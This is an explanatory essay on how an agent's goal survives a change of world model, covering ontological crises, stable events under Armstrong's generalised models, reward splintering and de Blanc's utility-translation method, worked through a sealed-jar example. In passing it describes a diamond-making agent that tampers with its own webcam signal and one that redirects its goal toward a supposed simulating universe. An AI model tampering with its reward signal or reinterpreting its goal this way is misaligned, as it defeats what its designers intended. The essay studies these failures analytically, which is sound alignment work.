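# Which events keep their meaning and probability when a world model changes

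## What changes when a world model changes, and why does it matter for a goal?

A world model describes the ways the world might be and gives each a probability. People and many computer programs use such models to predict what will happen and choose what to do. They sometimes have to revise these models, as when a chemist learns that a substance comes in two forms, a physicist replaces one set of basic quantities with another, or a robot enters a room missing from its map. After a revision, some of what the old model could describe keeps its probability in the new one, some gets a different probability, and some has no clear counterpart. This matters to any agent, meaning a person or program that acts to reach a goal, because the goal may refer to something the new model cannot express. The agent then has a better model of the world but cannot tell which of the outcomes it describes to aim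 for.

### States, events and utilities

An agent's model of a sealed jar has three states: the jar holds water (probability 0.5), holds oil (0.3), or is empty (0.2). A state is one complete way for things to be, described as finely as the model allows. Exactly one state is true, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), following the statistician Leonard Savage, treats an event as the set of states in which it is true. "The jar holds a liquid" is the set containing water and oil, and its probability is the sum of theirs, 0.8. Three states yield eight events, counting the one that is always true and the one that never is. No set of the model's states corresponds to "The jar holds heavy water", so the model gives that sentence no probability at all, rather than a low one.

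A goal enters as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In Savage's scheme an act fixes an outcome for every state, and the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility:

U(act) = Σ u(outcome of the act in state s) × P(s), summed over all states s.

Savage's theory fits the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Suppose a walk with the umbrella is worth 7 in any weather, and a walk without it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If the probability of rain is 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, so the walker should take it. If the probability is 0.2, the expected utility is 8, so the walker should leave it. The decision depends on the probability of a single event, rain, and on what counts as rain. For the jar, let the utility be 1 if it holds water and 0 otherwise.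 Taking the jar then has an expected utility of 0.5.

Since the jar is sealed, the agent never sees what is in it and has to infer the contents by weighing the jar or shaking it and listening. The contents are a latent variable, which is a quantity that explains the observations in a model but isn't directly observed. A standard example is the bias of a die, which explains what the observed rolls have in common. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this example, and starts from the fact that two models can agree on every prediction about the observations while their latent variables differ completely. So a new model can pass every test that the old one passed and still have nothing that corresponds to the old one's "water". This matters for goals because they are usually about latent variables, such as the contents of the jar, and seldom about observations, such as the reading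 on the scale.

### Four kinds of change

The mildest change leaves the states alone and alters only their probabilities. The agent shakes the jar, hears liquid, and rules out "empty". The standard rule for new evidence, Bayesian conditionalization, sets the probability of an event X after learning E to P(X and E) / P(E). Water goes from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and oil from 0.3 to 0.375. Water is still five-thirds as probable as oil. Philosophers largely agree on this rule. According to *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022), they agree much less about what to do when someone learns no new fact but starts to consider new possibilities.

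In a refinement, old states split into finer ones. Pettigrew imagines a friend, Jan, whom you class as left-wing or right-wing, with probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Then you learn to distinguish libertarians from authoritarians, and have four possibilities, each of which falls under one of the old two. "Jan is on the left" is now the set containing left-libertarian and left-authoritarian, so the old event is easy to identify in the new model. A refinement can also split some states and leave others whole. In de Canson's main example in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it must be a novel or poems. The thought that it might be a paperback or a hardback splits both states, while the thought that poems come in verse and in prose splits only the poems state.

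An expansion adds a possibility incompatible with every old state. This happens when the owner of the wrapped book, who had never heard of short stories, learns about them. Adding mercury as a possibility for the jar would also be an expansion. The three old probabilities already add up to 1, so mercury can have a positive probability only if at least one of them falls. Expansion also occurs in artificial agents. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a learning program that initially knows only some of the real states. The program adds a state to its known set whenever an action takes it there, while its list of available actions stays fixed.

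De Canson denies that expansion is a separate kind of change. She holds that the space of possibilities always included "something else", and that adding short stories splits off part of that catch-all, so the change is another refinement. Earlier writers avoided the catch-all because they saw no principled way to give it a probability, but she rejects that objection. For the jar, the answer depends on whether the old model had a catch-all. If it had included a fourth state, "anything else", with probability 0.01, adding mercury would have refined that state. It had no such state, so adding mercury counts as an expansion here.

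The most drastic change is replacement by a model with different basic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces how the historian of science Thomas Kuhn came to explain such changes. Within one theory, he held, two kinds may not share members unless one kind falls under the other, so no dog is also a cat. A scientific revolution sorts the same objects into new kinds that partly overlap the old ones. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's counted the earth as a planet and the sun as a star. "Planets orbit the sun" is therefore correct in Copernican terms and incoherent in Ptolemaic ones. Kuhn thought a historian could still compare such theories by learning both vocabularies, much as one learns a second language, but could not translate one into the other term by term.

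### The jar, described again

Actual revisions tend to mix these kinds. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that researchers have treated a family of problems as a single problem. It says these problems differ in difficulty and need different methods, and that changes in the level of detail are one large branch of the family. The jar's new model is also a mixture. It has five states and a link, which is a relation that pairs states of the old model with states of the new one.

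| New state | Probability | Old state or states on the other end of the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary water | 0.45 | water |
| heavy water | 0.02 | water |
| emulsion | 0.08 | water and oil |
| oil | 0.25 | oil |
| empty | 0.20 | empty |

Heavy water is water whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. If it were the only addition, the new model would be a refinement of the old one. The emulsion, fine droplets of one liquid spread through the other, prevents this because it corresponds to both water and oil, which the old model treated as mutually exclusive. This is a small case of the cross-cutting that Kuhn described.

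The link in the table reflects a decision to treat an emulsion as something that could have counted as either of two old states. Someone who had always taken "water" to mean only water would pair the emulsion with no old state, and the same discovery would then be an expansion. Under the table's link, it is unclear whether "water" includes the emulsion. Its probability is 0.47 if it covers only ordinary and heavy water and 0.55 if it also covers the emulsion, and neither matches the old model's 0.5. "Empty" and "the jar holds a liquid" don't have this problem.

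### The ontological crisis

The agent's goal assigns utility 1 to water and 0 to oil or an empty jar. These are states of the old model, so the goal doesn't specify a utility for a new state such as an emulsion. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. The crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to the states or objects of its old model, but the agent has come to regard a new model as more accurate. Until it translates the goal, it cannot rank the outcomes of its actions. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all,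 its utility function no longer has the inputs it needs. De Blanc also proposed a method for translating a utility function to a new model, but made only modest claims for it.

Precise definitions do not prevent the problem. *Ontology identification* considers an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, because diamond has a very precise definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the agent's model has "carbon atom" as a basic kind of object. When the agent learns nuclear physics, the common-sense response is to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. No one has a general formula that produces this response, and even with one, it would be unclear whether to count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The answer depends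 partly on what the goal was for. The jar's owner faces the same question about heavy water, which can put out a fire as readily as any other water but is no use to a laboratory that needs hydrogen without the extra neutron.

An agent that skipped the translation might still act. *Ontology identification* describes a version of the diamond-maker that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. Faced with the results of quantum experiments, it would infer that a gigantic computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's sensors. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe around that computer. The jar example can produce similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent puts 99% of its confidence in the new model, where nothing matches its goal and every outcome scores 0, and 1% in the old one. Taking the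 jar is now worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Though tiny, this value is the only thing that distinguishes one act from another, so a model that the agent almost entirely disbelieves would determine everything it does.

People go through something similar. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild aims that made sense only within the old view. Smaller changes can cause the problem too. A program that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally has changed the terms its goal relied on, and *Ontology identification* predicts that this will happen long before a program discovers new physics.

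One option is to state the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs. The goal then stays well defined, because the set of possible inputs is the same whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want changes in the world. An input signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to bring them about. For example, a diamond-maker that has to maximise pictures of diamonds can do very well by taking over its own webcam.

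### Keeping the meaning and keeping the probability

When a world model changes, an event from the old model may not keep its meaning or its probability. It keeps its meaning if the new model contains an event that holds in exactly the same situations as the old one. It keeps its probability if the new model assigns that event the same probability as the old model did, given the same evidence and action.

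An event can keep its meaning while its probability changes. Suppose the agent had known nothing about the jar, and so had given water, oil and empty 1/3 each. It then learns that water comes in two forms, ordinary and heavy. Still knowing nothing about this jar, it gives each of the four states 1/4. In the new model, "the jar holds water" is the set containing ordinary and heavy water, and its probability has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew describes a person who reasons this way about Jan's politics, and he thinks the reasoning can be sound. Whether or not it is sound, it can change a decision, because an agent that wanted water and could have a sure 0.4 units of utility instead would have turned the jar down before the split and would take it afterwards.

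A label can also keep its probability while its meaning changes. Suppose the agent's software stores probabilities in numbered slots, and slot 2 used to hold oil, at 0.3. In the new version, a programmer uses slot 2 for everything except pure oil and pure ordinary water, but forgets to change the heading. The slot now covers heavy water at 0.02, emulsion at 0.08 and empty at 0.20, which add up to 0.30. An automatic comparison of the two versions would find "oil: 0.3" in both and report no change, although the event under that heading now excludes every jar of pure oil and includes every empty one. Similarly, the word "planet" stayed in use through the Copernican revolution, but its meaning changed to exclude the sun and include the earth.

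*The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes a shift in statistics, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining on new data, from a split in a concept, which more data of the same kind will not fix. It gives "helpfulness" as an example of a split concept, arguing that being helpful in a world full of AI-generated misinformation is different from being helpful in a world without it. The distinction is a good one, but the example is debatable, because one could equally say that helpfulness still means leaving people better off and that only the ways of doing it have changed. Deciding between these readings requires an account of which situations the old concept was about, and a concept learned from examples seldom comes with one.

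The definition includes the words "given the same evidence and the same action" because most changes in probability are appropriate responses to new evidence or to the agent's own actions. When the agent hears liquid in the jar, the probability of "empty" falls from 0.2 to 0 in both the old model and the new one. If the agent pours the contents away, that probability rises to 1 in both. This section concerns changes that come from redescription alone, where the two models assign different probabilities to the same event given the same evidence and action.

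But redescription and evidence often arrive together. A chemist weighs a full jar, finds it about a tenth too heavy for ordinary water, and thinks of heavy water for the first time. The measurement both adds a state to the model and makes that state likely. To separate the two effects, the chemist has to work out what probabilities the enlarged model would have assigned before the weighing. This is straightforward for "empty", because both models have a probability for it from before the weighing and the chemist can compare them. The old model has no probability for heavy water, so any earlier probability the chemist now assigns to it is a reconstruction made after seeing the measurement.

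## Which events survive when the link between old and new model is known?

In the jar example, the table supplied the link between the two models. Once the link is known, we can calculate which events survive. How an agent could find the link on its own is a separate problem. The calculation is easiest when every new state falls under exactly one old state. This happens whenever mathematicians add a new source of chance to a problem, and they have a standard way of handling it.

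### Extending a probability space

A model of one die roll has six states. Adding a second die requires a new model with 36 states, one for each pair of results. A map π sends each pair to the result of the first die, so the six pairs from (4, 1) to (4, 6) all go to 4. The old event "the first die shows 4" becomes the set of those six pairs, which is the event's preimage, meaning all the new states that π sends into it. The event's probability is now 6/36, which equals the original 1/6.

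Tao (2011), in *Topics in random matrix theory*, calls a new model an extension of an old one if the map reaches every old state and if, for every old event E,

P′(π⁻¹(E)) = P(E),

where P and P′ are the old and new probabilities and π⁻¹(E) is the preimage of E. The map determines what each old event means in the new model, and the equation requires the event to keep its probability. A refinement can have the map without satisfying the equation. This happened to the agent who knew nothing about the jar, for whom splitting water into two forms raised its probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

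Tao then states a rule, which he calls a dogma, that probability theory may study only what extensions preserve. Extensions preserve independence. Two events are independent if the probability of both happening is the product of their separate probabilities. For one die, "even" (1/2) and "at most 2" (1/3) are independent, because both happen only on a 2, which has probability 1/6. With a second die added, the three probabilities are 18/36, 12/36 and 6/36, which equal the original values, so the events are still independent.

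The number of states in an event can change when the model is extended. "The first die shows 4" contains one state in a model with one die and six after a second die is added. Tao compares this with arithmetic, where a prime number is prime in every numeral system even though its digits differ. This matters for goals because, if a programmer tells an agent to keep as many states as possible within reach, adding an irrelevant die to the model can change what the agent should do.

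*Probability Space Extensions and Relative Products*, a mathematical blog post, proves that an extension of an extension is an extension of the original, so an old event keeps its probability through any number of such revisions. It also shows how to merge two extensions made separately. Suppose one chemist splits the jar's water (0.5) into ordinary water (0.48) and heavy water (0.02), while another records whether anyone has opened the jar, and splits water into opened (0.2) and unopened (0.3). The merged model has a state for each pair of descriptions that agree on the old state. Every old event keeps its probability. The construction treats the two additions as independent once the old state is fixed, so "heavy water, opened" gets 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.008. That independence is a convention, and the true probability could differ because people may well open jars of heavy water less often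 than other jars.

Mathematicians writing on paper keep using an old event's name after an extension and seldom mention the map, but proof-checking software requires the map to be explicit. Ledvinka (2025), in *Formalizing Probabilistic Arguments*, describes how to do this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The user must build the larger space, carry everything over to it, show that each property still holds there, and carry the result back. Ledvinka calls the process clunky and asks whether a program could automate it for arguments that obey Tao's rule. An agent that revises its own model would need the same explicit record of which new states belong to which old event.

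### What the old model implies about a new event

An extension fixes the probabilities of old events, but the old model only limits the probabilities of new ones. A new event can be no more probable than the smallest old event that contains it, and no less probable than the largest old event inside it. Mathematicians call these limits the outer and inner measure. "Heavy water" lies inside "water" and contains no old event except the impossible one, so its probability is between 0 and 0.5. "Heavy water or oil" contains "oil" and lies inside "water or oil", so its probability is between 0.3 and 0.8.

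The old model can't narrow these ranges. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) states that the new event can take any probability between its inner and outer measure without changing any old probability. However, the ranges apply to only one event at a time. Ordinary water can also have any probability from 0 to 0.5, but the probabilities of the two forms must add up to 0.5, so the probability of one determines the other.

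For a laboratory that wants only heavy water, the jar is therefore worth anything from 0 to 0.5, and the old model doesn't determine whether the laboratory should prefer a guaranteed 0.4. For someone who wants water of any kind, the jar is worth 0.5 both before and after the extension.

### Links in both directions

The jar's new model is not an extension of the old one, because no map can send the emulsion to both water and oil. Stuart Armstrong devised "generalised models" to cover changes like this. In *"Generalised" models*, a talk he gave as a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, his examples include the succession of physical theories from Aristotle to quantum mechanics, and moral terms such as "honour" whose meaning has become unclear.

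A generalised model has features, states and weights. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a mathematician's critique from May 2022, describes a feature as a piece of information about the world with a set of possible values. A state fixes the values of all the features. Armstrong lets a feature have several values at once, because white light has many frequencies, or none, because white light has no height. The jar's new model could use two features: which water it holds (none, ordinary or heavy) and whether it holds oil. These give six combinations, and leaving out heavy water mixed with oil gives the five states in the table. The weights work like probabilities but need not add up to 1, although they do in the jar example.

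A link r pairs old states with new ones. For a set A of old states, r(A) is the set of new states with a link to at least one member of A. For a set B of new states, r⁻¹(B) is the set of old states with a link to at least one member of B. Writing Q₀ for the old weights and Q₁ for the new ones, Armstrong calls the link a morphism if, for every A and every B,

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

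No set has more probability than the set at the other end of its links. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. All the probability that leaves A must arrive in r(A), which may also receive some from elsewhere.

The jar's link passes the test. "Water" weighs 0.5, and the three new states it links to weigh 0.55. For "oil" the weights are 0.3 and 0.33, and for "empty" both are 0.2. The other old events pass too. We don't need to check the sets of new states separately, because both models' weights add up to 1. If some set B of new states outweighed r⁻¹(B), the old states with no link to B would outweigh the new states they link to, which the checks on old events rule out.

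The flow is also easy to find. Water sends 0.45 to ordinary water, 0.02 to heavy water and 0.03 to the emulsion. Oil sends 0.05 to the emulsion and 0.25 to oil, and empty sends 0.20 to empty. Armstrong proved that every morphism between finite models has at least one such flow. The linked pairs, weighted by the flow, form an "underlying model", which extends both the old model and the new one. The jar's underlying model has six states, including one with probability 0.03 that pairs water in the old model with the emulsion in the new one.

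This result is a version of Volker Strassen's theorem about probabilities. *Couplings and Matchings* (2022) gives a simple proof that the finite version of Strassen's theorem is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem of 1935. By Hall's theorem, each member of one group can be paired with a different acceptable partner from another group exactly when every subgroup of the first group has at least as many acceptable partners in total as it has members. *Universal Closest Refinement on Measurable Bipartite Relations* (2026) proves a related flow theorem for a broad class of infinite models, including those whose states are real numbers.

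### Stable events

Take an old event A, carry it along the link to r(A), and carry that back. If the result is A again, the event is stable. *Generalised models as a category*, the post in which Armstrong introduced the idea, calls such a set "r-stable". When the link is a morphism, a stable event keeps its probability, and the proof takes one line:

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(r(A))) = Q₀(A).

The first inequality is one half of the morphism condition, and the second is the other half applied to the set r(A). The last step holds because A is stable. The line begins and ends with the same number, so all the numbers in it are equal.

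An event A is stable if each state in A has a link and no new state in r(A) links back to an old state outside A. The link therefore never pairs a state where the old event is true with a state where its counterpart is false. If the link correctly matches old situations to new ones, a stable event keeps its meaning. The definition of stability doesn't involve probability, so the morphism condition is needed only to preserve the event's probability.

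The jar example can be changed so that an event keeps its meaning but not its probability, or its probability but not its meaning. Suppose the emulsion is linked only to water. Every old event is then stable, but the counterpart of "water" has probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the link is no longer a morphism and "water" keeps only its meaning. Now suppose the emulsion is linked to oil again, and the new model gives ordinary water 0.40 and oil 0.30. The link is a morphism again, and the states linked to "water" have a total probability of 0.5. But this match is a coincidence, and "water" is not stable because the emulsion is also linked to oil.

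### Listing the stable events

A model with 20 states has over a million events, so testing each one for stability would be slow. In finite models whose states all have links, a graph search can find the stable events instead. The graph has the old states on the left, the new states on the right, and a line for each link. A connected component is a group of states connected by paths, with no lines leading out of the group. Each component's old states form a set, and the stable events are the unions of these sets.

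To see why, suppose A is stable and contains the state x. Any old state that shares a new state with x is included when we map r(A) back to the old model, so it must already be in A. Repeating this argument shows that A contains the whole component of x. Conversely, suppose A is a union of components. Links from A never leave those components, so mapping A to the new model and back adds no states from outside A. It also loses none, because every state in A has at least one link.

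The search starts at any old state, follows every line it can, and marks each state it reaches. When no lines are left to follow, the marked states form one component, and the search starts again from an unmarked state. The jar has two components. Starting from water on the left, the search reaches ordinary water, heavy water and the emulsion on the right. The emulsion leads back to oil on the left, which leads to oil on the right. The other component is "empty" on both sides. So the stable events are "empty" (0.2), "water or oil" (0.8), the event that is always true and the event that is never true. "Water" is not stable, because following its lines to the right and back also reaches oil.

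Treating each component as a single state gives a coarse model with two states, "liquid" and "empty". The old and new models both extend it, so everything Tao's rule allows, including independence, carries over for stable events. Conditional probabilities carry over too, as long as the evidence is also a stable event. If the agent learns something only the new model can describe, such as that the jar doesn't hold heavy water, the probability of "empty" rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.98, or about 0.204, in the new model, but the old model has no matching update.

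Information theorists use the same search for a different purpose. Imagine that one person reads only the old model's description of a jar and another reads only the new model's. They can't talk to each other, but they want to give the same answer to some question. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes what they share as the label of the component that the jar belongs to, which each can work out alone. The amount of information in that label, called the Gács–Körner common information, is 0.72 bits for the jar. The mutual information, which measures how much one description helps to predict the other, is about 1.41 bits. Almost half of the mutual information therefore comes from good guesses about water and oil that no stable event captures.

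### When the probabilities do not fit

Now suppose the new model gives "empty" a probability of 0.1 and oil 0.35, with everything else unchanged. The links are the same, so "empty" is still stable and keeps its meaning. But the old "empty" has probability 0.2 and links only to a state with probability 0.1, so the link is no longer a morphism. The two models assign different probabilities to an event that both can describe, so at least one of the probabilities, or the link, has to be wrong.

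Adding a link from the old "empty" to the new "oil" would repair the condition, because the missing 0.1 could then flow there. But it would also join the two components into one, leaving only the two trivial stable events. Linking every old state to every new state always gives a morphism when the old and new weights have the same total. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a link is correct, especially if someone added links to pass it.

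Armstrong also wanted to allow links between models that disagree, such as Newtonian mechanics and relativity. These nearly agree at low energies, and relativity is more accurate where they diverge. He measures a link's imperfection as the smallest total change to the two models' weights that would make it a morphism. For the altered jar this total is 0.2, which can be achieved by subtracting 0.1 from the old "empty" and adding 0.1 to the old "oil". If each model's weights add up to 1 and every state has a link, a stable event's probability can differ between the models by at most half this total. For "empty" the difference is exactly half, 0.1.

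Computer scientists who compare randomised programs use a similar allowance. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) replaces the first half of the morphism condition with Q₀(A) ≤ e^ε × Q₁(r(A)) + δ, where ε allows for a proportional error and δ for a fixed one. If ε is 0 and both halves hold with this allowance, a stable event's probability can change by at most δ. The altered jar needs a δ of 0.1.

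Ordinary learning also breaks the condition. If the agent hears liquid and updates only the new model, the old state "empty", which has probability 0.2, links to a new state with probability 0. Armstrong tried weaker conditions, such as requiring only that every possible old state has a link to some possible new one, but this update fails them too. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* concludes that nobody has yet identified the right class of links for studying such changes. This is a serious objection to a general theory of how models change. It matters less for the narrower question of which events survive redescription, because the agent can update both models on the same evidence before comparing them.

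### Armstrong's refinements, and splintering

Armstrong uses "refinement" more broadly than the sense given earlier. For him, every old state has at least one new state that maps to it, and the new probabilities are at least as good as the old ones by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity. Some new states may map to no old state, so his refinements include expansions. He distinguishes several types of refinement, which affect old events differently.

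| Type of change | Armstrong's example | Effect on old events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better probabilities for the same states | predicting refraction from the sine of the angle instead of the angle | keep their meaning, change probability |
| More states, same features | moving from a training setting to a wider test setting | keep their relative weights among the old states, may be unclear for the new ones |
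| A new feature that makes no difference to the old predictions | adding mild rotation to planets that never collide | keep both meaning and probability |
| A new feature that bears on the old ones | adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics | keep both until the agent learns something about the new feature |
| A new feature that corrects the old predictions | moving from the ideal gas law to van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of molecules | keep their meaning, change probability |
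| Splintering | happiness and smiling come apart | have no single natural counterpart |

Suppose a program has a reward defined on the old model's states. A reward on the new model extends it if the two agree wherever a new state maps to an old one. The old reward splinters if it has no natural extension, or if it has several that disagree. A feature splinters if a reward for that feature would splinter.

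Armstrong's example is a program that sorts objects and gets a reward for each cube it finds. All the objects it has seen are either smooth red cubes containing palladium or furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark, so counting red objects has always given the same total as counting cubes. One of Armstrong's slides introduces a furred red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow. The program should count this egg if the rule is to count red objects, but not if the rule is to count cubes, and the old rewards don't favour either rule.

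Without the word "natural" in this definition, almost any new object would splinter almost any reward, because "count red objects, except this one" also fits everything the program has seen. Armstrong therefore admits only rewards that have a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new model's features, with some tolerance for error, and he requires those features to have simple definitions too. He doesn't specify how to measure simplicity or how much error to tolerate, so two people can apply the definition to the same case and disagree about whether anything has splintered. When a reward does splinter, he suggests that the agent act cautiously or ask a person.

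A stable event can still splinter. In the old jar model, "the jar holds a liquid" and "the jar isn't empty" are the same event, the set containing water and oil. Suppose the new model adds sand, with no link to any old state. The old event is still stable, because mapping it to the new model and back involves only linked states and returns it unchanged. But a jar of sand isn't empty and doesn't hold a liquid, so the two descriptions now refer to different events, and the old model gives no reason to choose one over the other.

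The morphism condition also requires the sand to have probability 0, because the sand links to the empty set, which has probability 0. So an expansion that gives a new possibility positive probability can never be a morphism, and the proof that stable events keep their probability doesn't apply to it.

### How much is left when the link is dense

Two components give four stable events, and a hundred components would give 2¹⁰⁰. But components merge easily. Seven links are enough to join the jar's three old and five new states into one component, and the table already has six. Suppose a jar with a thin film of water counts as "empty" in the old model and "ordinary water" in the new one. With a link between those two states, "empty" and "water or oil" are no longer stable, and the only stable events left are the one that is always true and the one that is never true.

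In larger models, such accidents can happen in more ways. If there are a thousand states on each side, and each has ten randomly placed links on average, the chance that all the states are in one component is about 90%. Real links are not random, and a careful modeller would expect them to cluster, but a single vague new state that could correspond to any old state would join all the old states together. Statisticians sometimes welcome this connectedness. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) uses it, in the same kind of graph, to guarantee that a useful rule for reasoning about independence holds. But if a goal depends on stable events, connectedness leaves no informative events for it to refer to.

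The search also ignores how much probability a link carries. If the emulsion had a probability of one in a million, it would still join water to oil. The same feature appears in information theory. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities can produce a large change in its value. Csirmaz (2023) proves in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* that two people comparing a long series of jars can extract nothing in common unless the graph falls into separate blocks, even if they accept a small chance of error.

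*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* attributes part of the difficulty to the links, which only record whether two states are related, while the models assign probabilities. It suggests replacing the link with a joint probability for each pair of old and new states, chosen so that the totals match both models. The jar's flow is an example, and it can be used to rank imperfect counterparts for "water". If the counterpart is "ordinary or heavy water", the two events disagree with probability 0.03, the part of the emulsion's probability that came from water. Including the emulsion in the counterpart raises this to 0.05, the part that came from oil. So the first counterpart is the better match, and for an agent that only has to decide whether to take this jar, an error of 0.03 may be small enough to ignore.

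However, the error depends on the probabilities, which actions change. An agent that can choose among many jars, or shake water and oil together, could make an emulsion almost certain. "Water" and its best counterpart might then disagree nearly all the time. A stable event does not have this problem, because stability depends only on which states have links. If the link is right, "empty" picks out the same jars in both models whatever the agent does to them.

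## How is the link found when nobody supplies it?

An agent that has just built a better model has no table that pairs the old states with the new ones, but it can compare how the two models behave. If an old state and a new state produce the same sensor readings, and each action leads from both to states that also match, they probably stand for the same situation. De Blanc turned this comparison into a calculation in his 2011 paper on ontological crises.

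### De Blanc's method

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can be random. A model consists of a table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x and one table A of reading probabilities. Both models must have the same actions and readings.

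The aim is to find a stochastic map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state might correspond to one old state for certain, or to two with probability 0.5 each. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should pair the states one to one, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. The search has five steps:

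1. Start with random values for φ and for a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.
2. For each new state and each action, translate the state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
3. For each new state, compare the readings the new model predicts with those the old model predicts for the translated state.
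4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the two models swapped, and add up all the differences.
5. Change the maps slightly, keep the change if the total falls, and stop when no small change lowers it.

De Blanc measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)), where P is a model's own prediction and Q is the translated one. The divergence is 0 if they agree and infinite if the translation rules out something the model considers possible. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the total to minimise is

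Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search stopped at several different solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs. For comparison, the last column adds a second goal in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

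| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, which return with probability almost exactly 1, much as a stable event does, but not for the new middle square, which returns with probability 0.276 and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours. If the agent's charger had been on old square 3, the map would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, but nothing in the calculation shows where the charger is.

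De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous.

### Objections to the map

Readers raised two objections in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about choosing a model remain open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, and worried that an agent using it might change models erratically. If a model predicts 50:50 and the translation gives 90:10, the divergence is 0.51, but with the two swapped it is 0.37. However, de Blanc's total contains a term for each direction, so it stays the same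 if the old and new models are swapped. The asymmetry has a milder effect, penalising a translation more for ruling out real possibilities than for allowing false ones.

A more serious problem is that φ can distort a goal that comes in degrees. In the table's last column, the steps from left to right are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Someone who wanted to be far to the right would probably give the five squares evenly spaced values of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Suppose the agent can stay on square 4 or take a gamble with a 70% chance of square 5 and a 30% chance of square 1. The gamble is worth 2.1 under both goals. Square 4 is worth 2 under the translated goal and 2.25 under the evenly spaced one, so the agent should gamble under the first goal and stay under the second. φ determines which old squares a new one resembles, but the agent also needs a rule for filling in the values between them.

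The search may also be unnecessary in many cases, because the evidence for a new model often suggests the link. Special relativity came with a rule for adding velocities that reduces to Newton's at low speeds, so physicists didn't have to search for the correspondence. The method is more useful when a program learns a new model from data and numbers its states arbitrarily. Even there, the blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls de Blanc's paper a preliminary attempt that leaves a great deal of work to do.

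### Exact matches

De Blanc based his total on bisimulation, a computer science term for a match under which either of two systems can simulate the other. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) define it for world models with actions and observations. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they give each observation the same probability and have the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Merging equivalent states leaves the probability of every sequence of observations unchanged, whatever the agent does. Walking from the left end to the right takes three steps in one corridor and four in the other, so the two corridors have no exact match and de Blanc's total can't reach 0.

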